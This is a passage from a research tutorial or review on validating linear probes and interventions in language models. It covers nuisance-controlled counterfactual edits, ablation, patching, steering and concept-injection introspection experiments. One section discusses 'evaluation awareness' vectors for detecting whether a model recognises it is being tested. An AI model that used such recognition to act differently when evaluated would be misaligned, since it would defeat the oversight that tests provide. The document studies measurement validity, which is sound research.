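Crowd workers had already written the restaurant edits, and a language model proposed the edits for the other settings. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, and in the Amazon reviews it changed "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

An edit can easily change the target too, so two language models compared each original with its edited version, without being told which was which. One of them had also proposed the edits to the biographies and the Amazon reviews, so it was partly judging its own edits. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that it left the target unchanged, made no other major change in meaning and didn't reduce fluency. The judges also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein checked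 this with a word list. Klein also used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score moves after any small change to the text.

Each probe used a text's average activation at one of seven depths. Three families of probes used no information about the nuisance: differences of class means, logistic regression, and partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the label. Across different configurations and depths, these families gave 70 probes per setting and model. Another 35 were logistic regressions trained after Klein removed the nuisance's average directions from the activations.

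### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

In the main test, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90 per cent of the training texts. Klein counted a probe as equivalent to the most accurate one if the 90 per cent confidence interval for their difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero. These are the ranges of counterfactual change among equivalent probes that used no nuisance labels:

| Target and nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
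|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments on food moved the most sensitive Qwen probe's "service" score by 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. The least sensitive equivalent probe's score moved by 54 per cent of the gap. Placebo edits had a median absolute effect of 0.01 to 0.06 across the settings, but they also changed less text than the restaurant rewrites.

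More accurate probes were not consistently more or less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and counterfactual change was −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the food, and +0.38 for Gemma on biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive to gender. These figures are only descriptive because many of the probes are close variants of one another.

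Convergent evidence did not identify the good probes either. Edits to the service comments, the target, moved every near-best probe by 84 to 119 per cent of the class gap, including those that also responded strongly to the food.

Much of the sensitivity comes from the training data. In natural Amazon reviews, the first person is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66 and 68 per cent), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64 and 30 per cent). But when Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with sentiment in training, the median counterfactual change was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Training can therefore make a probe depend on an attribute that has no natural connection with its target.

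Training on data in which target and nuisance were unrelated brought the average change to within 0.08 of zero in the other three settings. For restaurant reviews, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen's near-best probes. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the median absolute change there was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebos. This may be partly because the directions for service and food overlap in the activations, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and balancing the training data does not remove that overlap.

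### Choosing a less sensitive probe

A researcher usually chooses the probe with the highest accuracy on development data. Klein compared this with choosing the probe that does best on the conflict test, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The table gives the counterfactual change of the chosen probe on test data, averaged over three training samples:

| Setting and model | Highest accuracy | Best on the conflict test | Same, with nuisance-erased probes included |
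|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment (first person), Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment (first person), Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For negation, the usual choice was already at 0.04, so there was little to gain. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 for the middle column and 0.007 for the last. Choosing by leakage was less reliable and made the negation results slightly worse. Even the best choice for service in Qwen moved by a third of the class gap, so the conflict test helps pick a better probe, but that probe may still be poor.

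The conflict test can also reveal a problem when good edits are hard to make. In another setting, the target was whether a comment is toxic and the nuisance was whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most of the edits, often because swapping the group also changed the claim. When the target and nuisance were correlated in the training data, the near-best probes scored below 0.5 on the conflict test, meaning they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

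### How far to trust the edits

Klein checked the judges against human labels for the restaurant reviews. Of the edits that both judges accepted, 94 per cent were correct by those labels, but the judges rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein deliberately reversed the opinion in edited Amazon reviews, at most 8 per cent of the bad edits passed both judges. Up to 18 per cent of changes in the strength of an opinion passed.

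Strength is especially hard to hold fixed when editing negation. "Not good" and "bad" are both negative, but "bad" is stronger, so an edit that removes the negation may also change the target slightly. Two other language models marked 12 to 22 per cent of the accepted negation edits as wrong in some way. Klein's ranking of probes by sensitivity hardly changed with a looser filter, so the comparison between probes is more reliable than the exact values.

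The study covers linear probes on two models of similar size, with one named nuisance in each setting. A probe that ignores gender may still depend on the length of the biography. The 90 per cent correlation is close to the natural correlation in the biographies, where 85 per cent of the surgeons were men and 91 per cent of the nurses were women. In the first-person setting, it is an artificial stress test. The edits only show what in the text changes the score, not whether the model uses the same information.

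### Relatedness as the target, distinctiveness as the nuisance

The method should also apply to pairs of words, though Klein did not test it there. Let the target be whether two words are linked in meaning, and the nuisance whether the second word is distinctive, for example because it is rare. With invented scores from two probes, the four cells might be:

| Pair | Linked | Second word | Probe A | Probe B |
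|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat, cap | yes | ordinary | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| hat, trilby | yes | distinctive | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| hat, spoon | no | ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| hat, trivet | no | distinctive | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Both probes rank the linked pairs above the unlinked ones and pass the conflict test, which compares "hat, cap" with "hat, trivet". A nuisance edit replaces "cap" with "trilby" or "spoon" with "trivet". The counterfactual change is the resulting rise in score divided by the class gap. In probe A, the edit raises the score by 0.02 and the gap is 0.81 − 0.21 = 0.60, so the counterfactual change is 0.03. In probe B, the edit raises the score by 0.30 and the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, so the counterfactual change is 0.60. Swapping in a rarer word can therefore produce more than half of what looks like a link in probe B.

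A real test needs many such sets of four, and several checks on the edits:

- The link must stay equally strong. "Trilby" may be closer to "hat" than "cap" is, since bottles have caps too. People can rate the relatedness of all the pairs, and the researcher can keep only edits that leave the rating about the same.
- Rarity is only a stand-in for distinctiveness. It is better to choose words by their distance from the average activation at the layer the probe reads, or by their average score with many unrelated words.
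- Placebo edits should replace one ordinary word with another, such as "spoon" with "fork".
- If item effects multiply, a distinctive second word will raise the score more when the first word is distinctive too. Some of the pairs should therefore start with a word like "fez".

To test whether a probe responds to unexpectedness, the researcher can keep both words and change the sentence around them. For example, "The hat and the cap lay on the shelf" could become "She buttered the hat and the cap". If the probe is meant to measure shared meaning rather than co-occurrence, a large change in its score counts against it, because the two words are related in the same way in both sentences.

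### Topic as a nuisance

When the nuisance is too broad to edit, the researcher can test the probe on values of the nuisance that were absent from the training data. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers a task, measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. Gemma 3 27B tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests, so a probe could predict its choices well by detecting only the topic.

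When the probe was trained on 13 of the 14 task topics and tested on the one left out, the correlation with the model's preferences fell from 0.867 to 0.834 in Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen 3.5 122B. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore does not depend on having seen the topic. But this test would not rule out a feature that occurs in every topic, such as difficulty.

A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents the task's content but not this model's preferences, shows how well content alone predicts those preferences. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, this baseline reached only 0.35 on held-out topics. A probe on Gemma before it was trained as an assistant reached 0.63, so a large part of the signal was available without the finished assistant's preferences. The later paper used a much larger encoder, but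 its probes on the model still did better than the encoder baseline, by a wider margin on held-out topics.

Gilg and colleagues also found that directions with similar accuracy on familiar topics can differ greatly in accuracy on held-out ones. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The later probes were almost as accurate as the first on familiar topics, but their accuracy collapsed on held-out topics, which suggests that they relied on features specific to each topic.

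The reverse experiment keeps the task fixed and changes the target. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topic, and gave Gemma a response that carried out each task. The probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower than the harmless one for the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher when the prompt told the model to play an evil character. If the probe read only the task, the prompt could not have reversed this difference.

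However, the encoder also responded to the new prompt, which is itself text. Its difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, a shift in the same direction as the probe's and about two fifths as large. A description of the conversation may therefore explain part of the probe's shift, but in this comparison it did not produce the reversal. The probe also did not track the new preferences when the researchers created a sadistic character by finetuning Qwen instead of prompting it. Its correlation with those preferences was −0.10.

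### Other concepts as nuisances

A measure of one state can also track neighbouring states. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this for the numbers language models give when asked how they feel. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn they asked, separately, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model was, on a scale from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probes for the same four states.

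This is close to Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which measures several qualities in several ways. If the ratings are specific, the "focused" rating should follow the focus probe more closely than the other three probes.

A state's rating was often more strongly associated with another state's probe than with its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating rose by 0.67 standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in the wellbeing probe, but by only 0.03 for the same rise in the focus probe. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, a rating's association with its own probe was on average 0.08 lower than its strongest association with any other probe.

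That comparison is demanding, because the strongest of three probes will often outrank the rating's own probe by chance. Martorell and Bianchi therefore shuffled which probe belonged to which state within each model. After shuffling, the average difference was −0.15, so the ratings were somewhat more closely related to their own probes than expected by chance ($p = 0.013$). But a rating's own probe ranked first in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 after shuffling.

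Similarity between the probes explains little of this result. The cosine between two probes accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in these associations, and the correlation between their scores for about 11 per cent. The probes had also passed their own tests. For example, when the researchers told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, the probe scores differed as expected in almost every case. The lack of specificity therefore more likely comes from the ratings, although no probe measures a state perfectly.

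These associations use the activation at the start of the answer, after the model has read the question. The question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved them just as much. Before the question, the average association between a rating and its own probe was only 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the state. Asking the question was also a nuisance, which the researchers could detect only because they had readings from before and after it.

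### The prompt as a nuisance

The wording of the prompts used to build a concept vector can matter more than the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined vectors for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers build such a vector by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. They then report how well the vector separates new examples, and some conclude that larger models are more aware of tests.

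Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then used the same tasks with all 36 pairings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairings and negative for 15. Three pairings that used the same test announcement had correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82, so changing only the "ordinary" prompt reversed the conclusion.

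The vectors' directions also depended much more on the prompts than on the tasks. Pairs of vectors built from the same prompts but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for pairs built from different prompts. A researcher who checks a vector only by repeating the procedure with new tasks would conclude that it is extremely stable.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. Much of the rest was an interaction, because different prompts ranked the models differently. With $k$ pairs of prompts and $n$ sets of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

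$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{P}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{U}{kn}}$$

where $M$ is the variance between models, $P$ and $I$ are the variances of their interactions with prompts and items, and $U$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable comparison. With one pair of prompts and one set of items, it was 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the prompt interaction was 13.4 times the item interaction. Adding prompts without limit would raise it to 0.54.

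Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine pairs of prompts to reach the conventional 0.80, if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The exact figures depend on four models and on the prompts Noël wrote. In two other model families, the correlation with size was also positive in some cases and negative in others, but the effects differed in magnitude.

A second problem is that the examples used for scoring differed in format. The "test" examples were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "ordinary" ones were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with no consistent meaning by randomly reversing the differences between paired prompts, and these reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores published in an earlier study. Averaging over many prompts would make the comparison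 more repeatable, but a direction that responds to the multiple-choice format could still score well.

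## Test whether the model uses the link

Even if a pair probe reads a link in the activations rather than a nuisance, the model's output may not depend on that link. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B's activations predicted the correct answers to short logic problems with an AUROC of up to 1.00, although the model answered "yes" almost every time.

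A model's scores can depend on a variable even when its answer does not, as in a small example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Let $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model's scores for its two possible answers be $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score changes with $Z$ but is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer. An experiment that records only the answer would miss this dependence, so measuring the scores or log-probabilities is better.

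A representation can also influence the output even when probes fail to read it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 task-model combinations even though three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from an activation while the model is running. To remove a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with

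$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and lets the model continue from there. If its performance falls, it was probably relying on something along that direction. Another option is to replace a component's output with its average over other texts. This usually disturbs the model less than setting the output to zero, which may be a very unusual value.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. To test the link between "dog" and "leash", a researcher could:

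1. Run the model on "Mia looked at the dog and picked up the" and save the activation at "dog" in one layer.
2. Run it on "Mia looked at the piano and picked up the".
3. Repeat the second run with the saved activation in place of the one at "piano", and measure the log-probability of "leash" as the next word.

The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{piano run}}{\text{dog run} - \text{piano run}}$$

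If the log-probability of "leash" is −2 in the dog run, −6 in the piano run and −3 after patching, recovery is 0.75, so the activation at that position is enough to restore most of the effect. But the patch transfers everything the activation contains about the dog, not just its link to leashes.

Steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to the model's hidden state $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. If adding a "dog" vector makes "leash" more likely in a text about neither, that direction can influence the output, but the model may not use it when reading ordinary text. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compares four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The vectors with the largest effects on the output were nearly at right angles to the features that a sparse autoencoder had found for those concepts.

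Harding also requires that the model be able to misrepresent a property. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing that representation to a noun should then correct the classification.

### Compare partners with strangers

If the model uses a link between "dog" and "leash", changing its representation of "dog" should affect its behaviour about "leash" more than its behaviour about matched words with no such link. These invented numbers show how far the log-probability of each next word falls when a researcher ablates the first item:

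| Ablated item | "leash" | "trowel" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| piano | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The fall of 2.1 includes some general damage, since ablating "dog" also makes "trowel" less likely and ablating "piano" also makes "leash" less likely. The part specific to the pair is

$$(2.1 - 0.9) - (0.8 - 0.6) = 1.0$$

If "trowel" had fallen by 1.9 after the ablation of "dog", this difference would be zero, and the large effect on "leash" would only show that ablating "dog" disturbs the model a lot. A real experiment needs many more items, for the same reasons that a table of scores does.

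The researcher should also measure behaviour that the ablation should leave unchanged. For example, an ablation that removes only the link to leashes should not stop the model from continuing "The dog began to" with "bark".

### Why removing one direction is not enough

Researchers often ablate the direction a probe finds and conclude that the model needs the information if accuracy falls, or doesn't need it if accuracy hardly changes. *Refit the Probe* challenges both conclusions, because the ablation may leave the information in place.

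The paper's three main tasks are tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. It uses four-layer transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (which update a running state as they read), along with three pretrained models of 130 to 410 million parameters.

The check is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation, even though the ablation reduced the model's accuracy on the task by close to a third.

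Suppose the activation stores a target $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating that copy changes the activation to $(0, y)$. The original probe then fails, but a new probe can read the second copy. If the model also uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second copy, its performance stays the same even though it needs the information.

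A more thorough method is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then removes all these directions from the running model and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. On the parity and permutation tasks, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9 per cent of the accuracy above chance. Removing the whole subspace eliminated 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4 per cent.

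The tenth combination, a state-space model on the parity task, was an exception in one training run. Removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, almost exactly chance, but the model lost no accuracy. The model could evidently solve the task without linearly readable parity at that layer, perhaps because the layer encoded parity nonlinearly.

The method works less well when it has to remove many directions. For brackets, it reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and removing 100 random directions was also very damaging. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before the limit.

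Random directions can also be an unfair control for ablation. Removing a direction has little effect if the activations hardly vary along it, even if a probe reads it well. *Refit the Probe* therefore also compares each probe direction with random directions along which the activations vary about as much.

### Changing the probe's score is not enough

Ablating a probe's direction will almost always change the probe's score, because the score is computed from that direction. In *Reading the Room* (2026), subtracting a "confusion" direction from the states of a recurrent world model lowered the probe's score by 0.586, compared with an average change of 0.001 for 50 random directions. Yet the paper concludes that the direction identifies states in which the model is unreliable but does not cause the unreliability.

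Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction did not necessarily influence the model's behaviour. The researchers identified substantially more of the influential features by combining the probe with statistics on when features were active.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models solving Sudoku and maze problems encode many properties of the task linearly, but that ablating the probe directions did about as much damage as ablating random ones. Given the results of *Refit the Probe*, this is only weak evidence that the models don't use those properties, because the information may have survived in other directions.

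### Logical validity

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When decodability is not enough* (2026) examines the gap between representing logical validity and using it. The main nuisance variable here is whether a conclusion is believable. Plausibility influenced all ten models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

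*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tests interventions using syllogisms that vary validity and believability separately. Ablating the believability direction raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100 per cent, removing the gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions. This is good evidence that believability had been affecting its answers. The result depended on building the direction from the same kind of syllogisms used in the test, and on a model that could already do the task.

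Llama 2 answered "no" to every syllogism, and no steering helped. That failure is weak evidence about whether its activations encode validity, because its answers did not depend on the argument even without steering.

### Noticing an injected concept and naming it

Distinctiveness can also mislead in interventions, because a large or unusual vector may disturb the model whatever it means. This matters for the concept-injection experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where Lindsey changed the model's activations instead of measuring them as he did in the instructed-thinking experiments. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added a concept vector, such as one for "bread", from just before the question until the end of the answer.

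At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never falsely reported one.

Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it is unsurprising on its own that the model names the concept. The output "yes, I detect an injected thought" is harder to explain this way, because it has no obvious connection with "bread". But the model could detect that its activations are unusual without identifying the concept as bread.

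Lindsey's controls support this possibility. Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, whereas the main tests used strength 2. Even at that length, the model detected only 9 of 100, so length alone doesn't explain the result. But reversed concept vectors, which have no clear meaning, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. The concept vectors also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

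Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. These are the ranges across injection layers, as percentages of coherent answers:

| | Noticed an injection | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9 | 1.3–13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7 | 0.7–12.9 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. If it had partly recognised the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to that concept. When the injection stopped before the answer, Qwen noticed it about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at later layers.

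Lederman and Mahowald's controls were closer to the original question than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At layer 30 and strength 6, where this problem was smaller, in 29 per cent of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real question, so a tendency to accept strange claims may explain some of Qwen's reports of injections in itself, but not all of them.

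Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, separated noticing an injected concept from naming it in Gemma 3 27B. They identified features that normally promote the answer "no" and become less active after an injection. Resetting these features to their normal values reduced the rate of noticing from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the model's answer already began with a claim of detection, the rate of naming the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

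Macar and colleagues tested differences between pairs of easily detected concepts. In 23 per cent of the pairs, the model detected both the difference and its exact opposite. A single direction that promotes "yes" could not explain this, because reversing it should promote "no". They also ruled out vector length as an explanation for why the model detects some concepts more easily than others.

There is some evidence that models also have access to the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) measured which concept a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters predicted after each injection. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time for "programming" and 38.9 per cent for "love". But it also predicted "programming" after other injections, at an average rate of 43.0 per cent. This large item effect means that the high accuracy for "programming" exaggerates how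 well the model recognised it. The model predicted "love" 8.1 times as often after that concept was injected as after other injections. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the right word more probable without the model recognising anything.

### Controls for steering a link

The same controls apply to steering with a "dog" vector. All the added vectors should have the same length:

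| Vector | Measured word | If the model uses the link | If any disturbance has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | leash | Large rise | Large rise |
| dog | trowel | Little change | Large rise |
| piano | leash | Little change | Large rise |
| random | leash | Little change | Large rise |

The "piano" vector is often a better control than the random one, because random vectors can be less disruptive than concept vectors of the same length. Reversing the "dog" vector is also useful. If the original and reversed vectors both make "leash" more likely, the effect probably does not depend on the meaning of "dog".

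The mix of examples should also be the same at every steering strength. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering at first seemed to raise the error rate from 5.3 to 30.3 per cent, but the increase came from combining types of examples with very different error rates. Within each type, the error rate stayed flat as the strength changed, and a random direction gave similar results.

### What a null result leaves open

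One attempt to replicate Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer in which it immediately noticed the injection and named the concept. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models and is not a general property of large post-trained models.

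Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model make that conclusion less convincing. Llama detected and named concepts most often when the researchers injected them at layer 30, but the failed replication tried only layers 70, 84, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald also found little at layer 70, where the detection rate was 4.3 per cent. However, their criteria were looser because they did not require the model to name the concept immediately, so Llama may detect injections without meeting Lindsey's standard.

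The replication also covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and used a compressed version of the model. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt had 20 trials. If the true success rate for one combination were 5 per cent, the chance of no successes would be $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a rate of 20 per cent in the settings it tested, but not against a low rate in a few of them.

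The injections did reach the model, since strong ones made it write about the concept, although the text was nonsense. A check like this is useful for any null result, because an intervention that changes nothing may have failed to reach the model.

Even an intervention that works as intended can miss a link that the model uses. The model may have another way to reach the same answer, or it may use the link at a different layer or in a different task. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read a property in Gemma, but steering with that property did not control the model's answers. The paper leaves open whether this was due to the property, the model or the task's numerical answers.
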